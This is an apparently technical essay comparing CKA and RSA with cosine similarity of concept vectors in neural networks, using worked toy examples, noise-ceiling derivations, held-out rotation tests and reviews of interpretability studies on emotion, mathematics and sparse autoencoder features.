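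| Sentiment and topic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentiment and good meal | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Topic and good meal | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

A and B have identical between-concept cosines, although their same-concept cosine is 0 for all three concepts. Between A and C, the same-concept cosine is 1 for both sentiment and topic and 0.8 for good meal, but the between-concept cosines differ.

Comparing whole columns of this table is a form of RSA, with concepts as the items instead of inputs. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, defines RSA without fixing which function fills the two tables or which compares them. If we fill the tables with cosines and compare them by correlation, A and B score 1, while A and C score 0.5. Klabunde and colleagues point out that anything that leaves the tables unchanged also leaves the score unchanged. Rotations don't change cosines, so this comparison ignores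 them, as CKA does.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) defines each concept's vector as its mean activation minus the average of those means over all concepts. The dot products between these vectors form a centred Gram matrix with one row per concept. The cosine between two such matrices is exactly linear CKA, calculated on concept means instead of individual inputs. Gangloff compared tables of cosines instead of dot products, and found that tables from different layers correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, even though the individual vectors changed more.

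One of the two tables can also be made by hand. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, looked for concepts such as "antonym" in Llama 3.1's attention heads, which carry information between tokens. They compared each head's table of similarities between prompts with a handmade table that had a 1 wherever two prompts shared a concept and a 0 elsewhere. They then built concept vectors by adding the outputs of the three best-matching heads. Because they chose the heads by RSA, a high RSA score for these vectors on the same prompts would be unsurprising.

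A fall in the between-concept cosine may mean only that a model has learned to separate two concepts better. Suppose that early in training the vectors for anger and fear are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine is 0.8 because the large first entry represents unpleasantness, which both emotions share. Later the vectors are (3, 3) and (3, −3), and their cosine is 0. The model now distinguishes anger from fear more strongly, but the same-concept cosine between the two stages is still 0.89 for each emotion.

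A model can distinguish two concepts even when the cosine between their vectors is high. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) built difference-of-means vectors for four emotions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli made each vector twice, using a separate group of five speakers each time. The cosine between the two angry vectors was 0.65, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between angry and surprise vectors from different groups. Yet a linear classifier trained on the same layer distinguished angry from surprised recordings with 87.5% accuracy.

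The similarity of the vectors mattered when Kuli used them for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. After Kuli added the angry vector, an emotion classifier gave the resulting speech an average probability of 0.33 for happy and 0.18 for angry. The sad vector, which was far from the others, steered well. Kuli also found higher cosines between concepts when their vectors were built from the same speakers, and attributed about a third of the apparent similarity to the shared voices.

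### Chance and noise

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine between a random vector of length 1 and the first axis is the vector's first entry. The squares of the vector's d entries add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 512 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.044.

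A small cosine can be clearly above chance. Gangloff compared concept vectors for 48 emotions with the directions that most increase the probability of each emotion's name. The average cosine was 0.06 in a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.09 in one with 32 billion, while the cosines between random directions had standard deviations of about 0.017 and 0.014. But a cosine of 0.09 means that moving a given distance along one vector moves only 9% of that distance along the other.

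The 1/√d rule assumes that all directions are equally likely, but activations usually vary much more along some directions than others. If random vectors have the same uneven spread as the activations, the standard deviation of their cosines is roughly 1/√D, where D is the effective dimension, defined as the squared sum of the variances along the principal components divided by the sum of the squared variances. For a layer with 4,096 units and an effective dimension of 25, that standard deviation would be about 0.2. It is safer to measure the baseline by building vectors from randomly chosen groups of texts, as Gangloff did with 90 texts per vector, and computing their cosines.

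Noise also limits how high a cosine can get. A concept vector comes from a finite sample of inputs, and another sample would give a slightly different vector. Split-half reliability measures this variation by taking the cosine between vectors calculated from two halves of the inputs. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) splits a set of patients this way, and compares its other cosines with the split-half cosine as well as with 1.

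Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured how reproducible sentiment vectors are in four language models. They used pairs of messages about the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed. They randomly split the pairs into halves of about 30, keeping all pairs on a topic together, and averaged the cosine between the two halves' vectors over 100 splits. With activations from the last token, the cosine was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Where the cosine was 0.10, a classifier on the same layer still identified the sentiment 62.5% of the time, with chance at 50%, so above-chance accuracy doesn't guarantee a reproducible vector.

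A simple model turns this reliability into a ceiling. Suppose each half's vector is the true vector plus random error at right angles to it, and the error's squared length is q times that of the true vector. The cosine between the halves is then r = 1/(1 + q). Using all the inputs halves q, so the reliability of the full vector is

g = 1/(1 + q/2) = 2r/(1 + r).

If two networks represent a concept in exactly the same direction, the expected cosine between their full vectors is √(g₁g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the two reliabilities. If the directions differ, the expected cosine is the true cosine multiplied by the same factor. Gangloff reports a split-half reliability of about 0.70 in the middle layers. If that is the raw cosine between halves, g is 0.82, and two networks with this reliability and identical directions would have an expected cosine of 0.82. An observed cosine of 0.70 would then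 correspond to a true cosine of 0.85.

The ceiling holds only if the errors in the two vectors are independent. Said and colleagues compared vectors from Hausa and Yoruba messages with vectors from the same messages after translation into English and back. The observed cosine exceeded the calculated ceiling in all 15 comparisons, in one case 0.93 against 0.86, probably because both vectors contained the same sampling errors. The same can happen when the vectors come from two checkpoints of a network run on the same texts. In such cases, a cosine above the ceiling doesn't indicate a mistake, but it may not hold for other texts.

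More inputs reduce the noise. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how noisy a vector is by the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. Even if this cosine is low, the average can be reliable when there are many pairs. For example, if individual differences have a cosine of 0.3 with the true direction and independent errors, two averages of 30 pairs each should have a cosine of about 0.75 with each other. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a concept activation vector falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random inputs without the concept. They kept the concept examples fixed, however, so adding random inputs doesn't remove the error from having only, say, 50 examples of stripes.

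The cosine also depends on the method used to compute the vectors. Said and colleagues found that classifier weights were less reproducible than differences of means in all 23 cases they could compare. For English in one small Gemma model, the cosine between halves was 0.52 for classifier weights and 0.86 for differences of means. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), classifiers trained on two datasets to identify an object's orientation had weights with a cosine of at most 0.20 within any one model. A same-concept cosine of 0.20 between two networks would therefore be weak evidence about the networks if each vector came from a different dataset.

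### A mean shared by all activations

A large component shared by all inputs raises the cosine between activations, just as it raises the cosine between uncentred Gram matrices. Kuli found a cosine of 0.713 between unrelated recordings in the model used to score emotions, and subtracted the mean before comparing them. Taking a difference of means also removes the shared component, because it appears in both averages and cancels.

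A different shared component can remain if all concepts use the same baseline. Gangloff built vectors for 136 mathematical concepts by subtracting the average over texts about subjects such as cooking and law. Each vector contained the difference between mathematics and those other subjects, as well as what was specific to "group" or "tree". If the shared part is twice as long as each specific part, and the specific parts are at right angles to it and to each other, the cosine between any two concepts is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Gangloff found an average cosine of 0.80 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.73 with general mathematics texts as the baseline.

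Subtracting the average over all concepts instead brought the mean cosine to 0.00. It also made the vectors more useful, because a text about a concept now scored higher on that concept's vector than another text with probability 0.75, up from 0.67 with the general mathematics baseline. The model was the same, so the fall in cosine came entirely from the choice of baseline.

Centring forces the mean of 0.00, so that value isn't evidence that the concepts are unrelated. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if all k have the same length, their average between-concept cosine must be −1/(k − 1). This is −0.007 for 136 concepts and −1 for two. Centred cosines can therefore be compared between networks only if both use the same set of concepts.

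### Cosines of activations averaged over tokens

Many studies compare texts by averaging the activations of all their tokens, which is called mean pooling, and taking the cosine between the averages. In May 2026, Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, argued that this score grows with the length of the texts. They model each token's activation as a shared mean μ plus independent noise. Averaging over n tokens leaves μ unchanged but divides the noise's squared length by n, so longer texts end up closer to μ, and to each other. For texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is about

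1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)),

where ρ is the squared length of one token's noise divided by that of μ. They also simulated random vectors with ρ at about 41. At that value, the formula gives a cosine of 0.20 for two texts of 10 tokens and 0.71 for two texts of 100 tokens, although the texts have nothing in common except μ. Tokens in real text are not independent, so the formula is only approximate.

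Mitra and Kumar then tested CodeLlama-7B, a language model for programming, on 164 problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier work had reported that such models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. They measured how much more similar each language was to Python than to the other languages on average, and tried to predict this from the ratio of the solutions' lengths, the depth of their syntax and the share of tokens in common. With mean-pooled cosine, the standardised coefficient for length was +0.86, and the three predictors explained 72% of the variance. With linear CKA, the length coefficient was −0.37, and the predictors explained 13% of the variance.

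The change of sign is good reason to distrust the original finding about Python, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of score. The cosine used averages over all tokens, while CKA used only tokens that appeared in both programs. Mitra and Kumar also calculated the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA for centred data, and its length coefficient was +0.51. The RV and CKA calculations must therefore have differed in procedure, perhaps because at least one used uncentred activations. The paper's formula for CKA has no centring step, and the paper wrongly says that the score is unaffected by any invertible linear map.

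The study concerns pooled activations, not concept vectors. In a difference of means, μ cancels regardless of text length. Length can still affect a concept vector if texts with the concept tend to be longer than texts without it, or if length dominates the activations. Said and colleagues checked for this by building a vector for sentence length. In one model, with Yoruba messages and mean pooling, the sentiment vector at its most reproducible layer had a cosine of 0.943 between halves of the data. Its cosine with the length vector was 0.997 in absolute value, so it was reproducible mainly because it measured length.

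## Why one score can rise while the other falls

During training, a network's CKA with another network can rise while its same-concept cosines fall. For example, we can keep network A from the earlier examples fixed, with its activation matrix X, and record a second network's activations for the same four sentences at three stages of training. At stage one, the second network's activations are Y, and it represents sentiment weakly and topic strongly. At stage two, it represents both equally strongly, and its axes have turned by 45°. At stage three, its strengths match network A's, but its axes have turned by 90°, so it has become network B.

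| Sentence | Network A (X) | Stage one (Y) | Stage two | Stage three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was wonderful | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| The film was wonderful | (2, −1) | (1, −2) | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| The soup was awful | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−2, 0) | (−1, −2) |
| The film was awful | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) | (1, −2) |

The concept vectors are again differences of means, with soup minus film for topic:

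| | Network A | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment vector | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |
| Topic vector | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | (−2, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| Same-concept cosine with A (both concepts) | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| CKA with A | 1 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 1 |

For stage two, the dot products between the second network's units and A's units are 8, −4, 8 and 4, and their squares add up to 160. The two norms in the denominator are √272 and √128, so CKA is 160/√(272 × 128) = 0.86.

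More generally, let a and b be the sums of squares for sentiment and topic in the second network, and θ the angle by which it has turned. Then

same-concept cosine = cos θ, CKA = (4a + b) / √(17(a² + b²)).

The angle doesn't affect CKA and the strengths don't affect the cosine, so any cosine from −1 to 1 can occur with any CKA from about 0.25 to 1. In real networks, however, a concept usually involves several principal components, and changing their relative strengths also changes the concept's direction. That is why "good meal" had a cosine of only 0.8 between networks A and C, which differ in strengths but not in axes.

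### Rotation changes the direction of concept vectors

Rotation never changes CKA, but in a wide layer a single rotation can move some concept vectors much more than others. Swapping units 17 and 400 turns a concept vector along unit 17 by 90°, but doesn't change a vector that uses neither unit. So we can't infer from one low cosine how far the whole layer has turned. The turn between seeds is usually large, as McCann's fitted rotations showed.

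Within a training run, the arrangement of inputs can also be more stable than the individual activations. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) follows networks that learn a series of tasks. In their later layers, CKA was 0.87 to 0.97 between neighbouring checkpoints and still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 intervening tasks. Over the same gaps, correlations between the two checkpoints' activations for the same input fell substantially. Rotation can explain only part of this drift, since a pure rotation would keep CKA at 1.

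Reinforcement learning can produce a similar pattern in language models. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. After unusually long training, the correlations between matching units fell, showing that the axes had shifted, while linear CKA stayed high. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, lowered both the correlations and linear CKA.

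*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses both scores for this reason, comparing models fine-tuned on clean data with models fine-tuned on data containing errors such as wrong labels. If the errors only rotated the activations, CKA would stay near 1 however far the cosine fell. Instead, the two scores showed similar patterns across layers, so rotation alone can't explain the changes. The paper also treats a low CKA as definitive evidence that the relations between inputs have fundamentally changed. That claim is too strong if it means that the network represents different things, because at stage one CKA is 0.47 even though both networks represent sentiment and topic along the same axes.

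### CKA can stay high when a weak concept disappears

Low-variance directions hardly affect CKA, so a weak concept can disappear almost without lowering it. Suppose that one network represents sentiment as ±5 and topic as ±0.5, and a second network has the same sentiment unit but an unrelated second unit:

| Sentence | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was wonderful | (5, 0.5) | (5, 0.5) |
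| The film was wonderful | (5, −0.5) | (5, −0.5) |
| The soup was awful | (−5, 0.5) | (−5, −0.5) |
| The film was awful | (−5, −0.5) | (−5, 0.5) |

For each network, the matrix of dot products between units has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Between the networks, the sentiment units have a dot product of 100, and all other pairs have a dot product of 0. CKA is therefore 100²/(100² + 1²) = 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999.

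Yet in the second network, the average over the soup sentences equals the average over the film sentences. The topic vector is (0, 0), so its cosine with the first network's topic vector is undefined. With more inputs, sampling noise would give the vector some small length and an arbitrary direction, and the cosine would usually be near 0. (A nonlinear rule could still recover the topic in this example by multiplying the two units, but no single direction represents it.)

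Cloos and colleagues showed that, in general, replacing the k-th principal component with unrelated noise of the same variance lowers the CKA with the original to about 1 − λₖ²/Σλ², where the λs are the components' variances. They compared this with normalised Bures similarity (NBS), a score closely related to Procrustes alignment, which falls to about 1 − λₖ/Σλ because it doesn't square the variances. In the example, NBS is 100/101, or 0.99. They also used an angular version of the Procrustes score, which falls more steeply near 1 and would be 0.91 here.

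The formula also gives the drop in CKA when a larger layer loses a concept. If the concept's component accounts for a share p of the total variance and the layer's effective dimension is D, replacing that component with noise lowers CKA by p²D. For a concept with 1% of the variance and an effective dimension of 25, the drop is only 0.0025.

A token's nearest neighbours can change for the same reason. In the comparison by Chan and colleagues after long reinforcement learning, linear CKA was high, but the two models' sets of five nearest neighbours for each token had an average overlap of only 0.455. The overlap is the number of neighbours in both sets divided by the number of distinct neighbours across the two sets, so the models shared roughly three neighbours out of five.

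High-variance directions can also lower CKA when the concepts haven't changed. For example, we can give network A a third unit that is always 0, and compare the network with a copy in which that unit is 4, −4, −4 and 4 for the four sentences. The new values average to zero within each sentiment and each topic, so both concept vectors stay the same. Both cosines are therefore 1, but CKA falls to 0.25.

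*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how far irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations. With very strong noise spread over many units, the score approaches √(D/n), where n is the number of inputs and D is the effective dimension of the representation without noise. If D is 25 and n is 1,000, this limit is about 0.16. Concept vectors are less sensitive to independent noise because they average over many inputs.

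### The two scores may come from different inputs

Researchers often calculate CKA on general text but build concept vectors from a small set of purpose-written prompts. A concept that is rare in general text then affects CKA much less than it would if CKA were calculated on the prompts. If a concept shifts activations by a distance d and occurs in a share f of the inputs, it adds a variance of f(1 − f)d². This is 0.25d² when half the inputs have the concept but 0.0099d², about 25 times less, when 1% do. Because CKA squares the variances, replacing the concept with noise lowers CKA about 640 times less in the 1% case, if the rest of the variance is similar.

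*Contravariance Theory* makes the related point that a score computed on a finite set of inputs can establish agreement only on those inputs, unless the networks' behavior on them determines their behavior on the rest. For example, two networks can agree on encyclopedia articles but differ on insults.

Changing the inputs can lower the cosine even when the network stays the same. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) built vectors for six emotions from stories, photographs of faces and generated images. Within one model, an emotion's text vector and image vector had a cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31, although both came from the same layer and so had the same axes.

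The choice of inputs also affected CKA more than the choice of model. Xing and colleagues calculated CKA over the six emotion vectors instead of over individual inputs. The median was 0.99 for different models with the same source of stories or images, and 0.90 for the same model with different sources. One set of face photographs accounted for many of the largest differences, because its vectors placed disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger. CKA tends to be high with only six items, so the difference between the medians is more informative than the medians themselves.

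### Centring removes a shared mean

CKA ignores the mean that all inputs share, but a cosine between uncentred activations includes it, so the cosine can be near 1 even when CKA is low. The shared mean can also make the cosine too low. If we add 10 to unit 1 in one copy of network A and to unit 2 in another, the activations for the wonderful soup become (12, 1) and (2, 11). Their cosine is 0.26, although CKA and the same-concept cosines are still 1. Tracking uncentred activations would therefore make a training run that only moves the shared mean look like a large change. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* avoids this in its fine-tuning comparison by centring the activations before taking cosines.

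### What a CKA near 1 guarantees

If linear CKA is exactly 1, one representation is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other after centring. This is because the dot products between a set of vectors determine the set up to a rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which compares vectors for words across language and vision models, relies on the same fact. Real scores are below 1, so we need to know how much the representations can differ from this exact match at a given score.

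A lemma in *Contravariance Theory* gives a limit. Let X and Y be two centred representations, K the Gram matrix of Y, and r the number of independent directions (the rank) in the difference between K and the rescaled Gram matrix of X. There is then a rotation Q and a scale τ such that

||Y − τXQ||² ≤ √(2r) · ||K|| · √(1 − CKA).

(If the second layer is wider than the first, Q also places the smaller space inside the larger one.)

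The proof has three steps. First, we choose τ so that the two Gram matrices have the same norm. The squared distance between them is then 2||K||²(1 − CKA), just as the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. Second, we add up the absolute values of the eigenvalues of the difference between the matrices. This sum is at most √r times the norm of the difference. Third, by the Powers–Størmer inequality, the sum is at least as large as the squared error of the best rotation.

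Dividing by the total variance of Y gives a form that is easier to interpret:

error as a share of the variance ≤ √(2r(1 − CKA)/D),

where D is the effective dimension of Y. In the example with a CKA of 0.9999, the limit is 2/101, or about 2%, and the best rotation has exactly this error. It reproduces sentiment perfectly and fails on topic, which has very little variance.

In a wide layer, the guarantee can be weak even when CKA seems high. For two layers of 512 units, r can reach 1,024 if there are enough inputs. With an effective dimension of 25, a CKA of 0.9999 limits the error to 9% of the variance, but a CKA of 0.99 limits it only to about 90%.

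Errors this large are possible. Suppose each network has nine equal components that together account for 60% of its variance and 487 small, equal components that account for the other 40%. The nine large components match between the networks, and the small ones are unrelated. CKA is then 0.99, but the error is 80% of the variance with the lemma's scale and 64% with the best scale, compared with 100% for always guessing the mean.

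Cloos and colleagues adjusted artificial data to reach chosen values of CKA and the angular Procrustes score at the same time, using one set of brain recordings as the target. When the Procrustes score was high, CKA had to be high too, but a high CKA still allowed a wide range of Procrustes scores. This is consistent with the lemma, whose limit becomes strict only when CKA is extremely close to 1.

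The limit on the squared error is tighter if the number of components stays fixed and none of their variances approaches zero. It then shrinks in proportion to 1 − CKA instead of the square root of 1 − CKA. But the lemma doesn't determine which rotation links the networks, so the cosine between their vectors for the same concept can take any value even when CKA is exactly 1. The lemma also applies only to linear CKA.

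### Testing a rotation on held-out concepts

A low cosine is often taken as a sign of rotation. For example, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) compares layers by the CKA of their emotion vectors and by the cosine between their valence directions (from unpleasant to pleasant), and it describes a valence cosine near 0 as a complete rotation. But noise or a change in the concept could also produce a cosine near 0. To separate these explanations, one can fit a rotation on some inputs and test it on concepts that played no part in the fit:

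1. Run both networks on the same fitting inputs and centre the activations.
2. Calculate XᵀY, the table of dot products between the units of the two networks. A singular value decomposition splits it into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. Dropping the stretch and multiplying the two rotations gives the Procrustes rotation Q.
3. Rotate the first network's vector for a held-out concept by Q, and take its cosine with the second network's vector for that concept.
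4. Repeat the fit after shuffling which input in one network goes with which in the other. This gives the permutation null, the cosine to expect when the pairing carries no information.

If the cosine rises from near 0 to near its noise ceiling, the low cosine came mainly from rotation.

Testing a rotation on the inputs used to fit it would be misleading, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports a Procrustes similarity between language models of 0.77 in late layers, measured on the words used to fit the rotation. The similarity was still 0.40 after shuffling the word pairs, even though shuffled pairs have no correct rotation.

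A fit on very few concepts leaves most of the rotation undetermined. Suppose we fit the rotation between network A and stage three using only the sentiment vectors. A quarter turn and a reflection both map (4, 0) to (0, 4), but the quarter turn gives the topic vectors a cosine of 1 and the reflection gives them −1.

Xing and colleagues ran the test on two vision-language models, Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL. The two models' vectors for the same emotion had cosines near 0 before any rotation.

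| Inputs used to fit the rotation | Mean cosine afterwards |
|---|---|
| Vectors for five emotions, tested on the sixth | 0.31 |
| 3,000 general photographs | 0.47 |
| 3,000 neutral faces | 0.70 |

The first row averages over seven sources of text and images, and the other two use photographs of emotional faces, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Control vectors in random directions gave held-out cosines near 0 in the first test. Rotation therefore explains a large part of the mismatch, and it was estimated from general photographs and neutral faces, without any emotion vectors or labels.

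Five vectors determine the rotation in at most five dimensions, and the layers have thousands. If a share s² of a held-out vector's squared length lies within those dimensions, the expected cosine is only about s², even if one network is an exact rotation of the other. The 0.31 therefore doesn't mean that the networks share only a little of the emotion's direction. Neutral faces probably did better than general photographs because they vary more along the directions that matter for faces.

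When one concept is held out of the fit, it also has to be left out of the centring. Vectors centred over all concepts add up to zero, so any five of six determine the last one.

A high held-out cosine can also come from a few high-variance directions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tested this by removing the ten largest of these directions, which lowered the cosine by only 0.016 about halfway through the network. *Double Trouble* (2026) uses another version of the held-out test to compare models with different language training. It fits the rotation on one set of English words, then checks whether held-out concepts have the same position along a semantic contrast in both models.

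If the cosine stays low after the rotation, the concept may have changed or disappeared, but noisy vectors or a poorly determined rotation could also be the cause and should be ruled out first. A classifier trained on the second network's activations can then show whether the concept is still present. If it is, the second network may represent it differently relative to other concepts, or may have stretched some directions, which a rotation can't undo.

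A general linear map can undo stretching but can also distort angles. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares rotations with more flexible maps between language models that each learned a different language. Without a map, an item's nearest match in the other model was correct 0.2% of the time. A rotation raised this to 88.7%. Linear maps that allowed stretching and nonlinear maps had smaller average errors (0.44 and 0.46, compared with 0.69 for the rotation) but found fewer correct matches. If a general linear map recovers held-out concepts and a rotation does not, stretching is probably why the rotation failed.

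### Reading the two scores together

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) warns that two layers can have high CKA but different features, or low CKA but related features, so each combination of the two scores has several possible explanations. "High" and "low" are relative to each score's chance level and, for the cosine, also to its noise ceiling.

| CKA | Same-concept cosine | Example | Possible explanations | What to check |
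|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Network A with itself | The main arrangement and this concept's direction agree on these inputs; weaker concepts may still differ | Cosines for other concepts |
| High | Low | Stage three (1 and 0) | Rotation; a weak concept has changed or disappeared; noisy vectors; different inputs for the two scores | Split-half reliability, then a held-out rotation |
| Low | High | Stage one (0.47 and 1) | Different strengths along the same axes; large variation unrelated to the concept; a shared mean in an uncentred cosine | Centring, then the variances of the main components |
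| Low | Low | Stage one turned by 90° (0.47 and 0) | Different arrangements and concepts; the same concepts after rotation and stretching; noise | A held-out rotation, then a general linear map |

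## Experiments that compare the two kinds of score

Few experiments measure both how a network arranges a set of items, using CKA or RSA, and which way its concept vectors point. The most complete ones compare layers of a single model. These layers share coordinates, so the cosine needs no alignment. For separately trained networks and for fine-tuning, the CKA or RSA score and the cosine usually come from different studies, often of different models.

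### Mathematical concepts across layers

Gangloff followed the vectors for 136 mathematical concepts through the layers of four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The cosine between a concept's vectors in adjacent layers was 0.88 to 0.90, and it decayed over a distance of about 10 or 11 layers. But the RSA between layers stayed at 0.98 to 0.99 from about a quarter of the way through each model to the second-to-last layer.

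Gangloff also built 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts drawn at random from the whole collection. Their vectors drifted at the same rate as the vectors of real concepts, so the drift comes from how the residual stream changes between layers, not from anything specific to "group" or "tree". A cosine of 0.9 between adjacent layers therefore doesn't show that a vector represents anything. A pseudo-concept's vector consists entirely of sampling error, and that error carries over from one layer to the next just as well as a concept does.

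To see how much of the drift was a rotation, Gangloff fitted a map between two layers on 75% of the concepts and used it to predict the vectors of the other 25%. Within the space spanned by the concept vectors, the map could only rotate them.

| Distance between layers | Held-out cosine without the map | Held-out cosine with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Four layers apart | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.79 to 0.91 |

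The map raised the cosine in all four models, so a large part of the drift is one rotation that all the concepts share. Such a rotation doesn't change RSA, which is why RSA stayed near 1 while the cosine fell. The map doesn't bring the cosine to 1, possibly because the concepts also change in ways that a rotation can't reproduce, or because the held-out vectors lie partly outside the roughly 100 dimensions that the fitted concepts determine.

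These cosines are probably too high. Between adjacent layers they reach 0.98, above the noise ceiling of 0.82 calculated earlier, because every layer processed the same texts and so the vectors share their sampling errors. Gangloff points out that these shared errors can inflate both the RSA score and the fit of the map. Using different texts for each layer would remove the effect.

### Valence directions in Apertus and Gemma

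*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports both CKA and the cosine similarity of a valence direction, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant. It uses vectors for 171 emotions in Apertus-8B (32 layers) and Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers). Each vector is the average activation over nine short stories about an emotion, with the main directions of variation among neutral stories removed. The experiment ran twice, once with stories written by Apertus and once with stories by Gemma.

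In Gemma, the CKA between the emotion vectors of any two layers was at least 0.73. In Apertus, it was close to 1 among layers 2 to 11, and layers 22 to 31 formed a second group of similar layers. Between these two groups, the arrangement of the vectors changed more, and CKA fell as low as 0.33 with Apertus's stories and 0.58 with Gemma's.

The valence directions agreed much less. In Apertus with its own stories, the absolute cosine between the valence directions of any two layers never exceeded 0.49, even among the early layers where CKA was close to 1. In Gemma with its own stories, it reached at most about 0.55 between adjacent layers. The paper concludes that similar representations in two layers don't guarantee a shared valence direction.

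That conclusion is correct, but rotation is a doubtful explanation for these numbers. A cosine of 0.55 corresponds to a 57° turn in a single layer, which is a large turn given that each block only adds its output to the residual stream. Gangloff's vectors turned by about 27° per layer, though this comparison is rough because the models and concepts were different. The paper suggests that some of the recovered directions may be noise. In the first half of Apertus's layers, the first principal component of the emotion vectors had almost no correlation with human ratings of pleasantness, so there was hardly a valence direction to compare.

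The method for choosing the direction could also produce low cosines. Where its correlation with the ratings is significant, the paper uses the first principal component as the valence direction, and this component can jump when nothing rotates. Suppose that in one layer the emotion vectors have a variance of 1.1 along valence and 1.0 along arousal (from calm to excited), and that in the next layer the two variances are swapped. The first component then switches from valence to arousal, and the cosine between the two first components is 0. CKA is

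(1.1 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 1.1) / (1.1² + 1.0²) = 2.2/2.21 = 0.995,

and the vector for each emotion has hardly moved. Something like this may have happened in Gemma. With Apertus's stories, the correlation between the first component and valence peaked at 0.79 and then fell to nearly zero by layer 18, while CKA showed no sudden change. Subtracting the average vector of a fixed list of unpleasant emotions from that of a fixed list of pleasant ones would give a direction that can't jump in this way.

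### Random rotations between seeds

The rotations that McCann fitted between Pythia-70m seeds were, as described earlier, almost exactly as far from no rotation as a random rotation would be (about 32). This distance alone is limited evidence of randomness. For a rotation R in d dimensions,

||R − I||² = 2d − 2 × (the sum of the cosines between each axis and its rotated version),

so a distance of 32 in 512 dimensions means only that these cosines average about 0. A highly regular rotation could have the same distance.

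McCann therefore ran two further tests. A rotation in many dimensions turns different planes by different angles, so McCann compared the full distribution of these angles in the fitted rotations with that of uniformly random rotations. A standard statistical test found no difference between the two distributions (p = 1.000). McCann also looked for the reordering of axes closest to each fitted rotation. The distance between them was 29.6, only 7% less than the distance of about 32 for a random rotation. The seeds therefore don't just have the same axes in a different order.

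The fitted rotation also let autoencoders trained on one seed work on another. In a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters, trained to match brackets, the autoencoder recovered 97.6 to 99.0% of the variance in another seed's activations after rotation. As a control, McCann gave it random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it recovered 94 to 98% of the variance. Most of the recovery could therefore come from lining up the directions of high variance, even if the individual features didn't match. A stricter test compares how strongly features respond to the same text, and by that measure the seeds still differed considerably after rotation.

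McCann's post *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026) says the rotation account would be refuted by two models with at least 10 billion parameters for which the fitted rotation doesn't improve reconstruction. This test is too easy to pass, because a fitted rotation can line up variances even when the features differ. Fitting the rotation after shuffling the pairing of texts would show how much improvement to expect from variances alone. The post also calls the comparison between checkpoints "the most dubious part of the experiment", because it covers one layer, one seed and one pair of checkpoints in Pythia.

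McCann doesn't report CKA for these models, so the experiment is evidence only about coordinates. It supports the view that rotation is the main reason concept vectors from different seeds have cosines near 0, at least in small models.

### Why the autoencoders' columns still matched

McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and matched the columns of their decoders. The cosines between matched columns were high even without rotation. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of columns had a match in the other autoencoder with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine with the best match was 0.91 to 0.93.

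This is puzzling if the two seeds produce activations that differ by a random rotation Q. Rotating every column of the first network's dictionary by Q would give a dictionary that works equally well for the second network, but each column would have a cosine near 0 with its rotated version. Searching for a better match wouldn't help much, because the best of 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.16 with a given column.

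McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. This doesn't explain why the decoders agree, because each decoder has to produce activations in its own network's coordinates, and a rotation should affect it as much as it affects the encoder.

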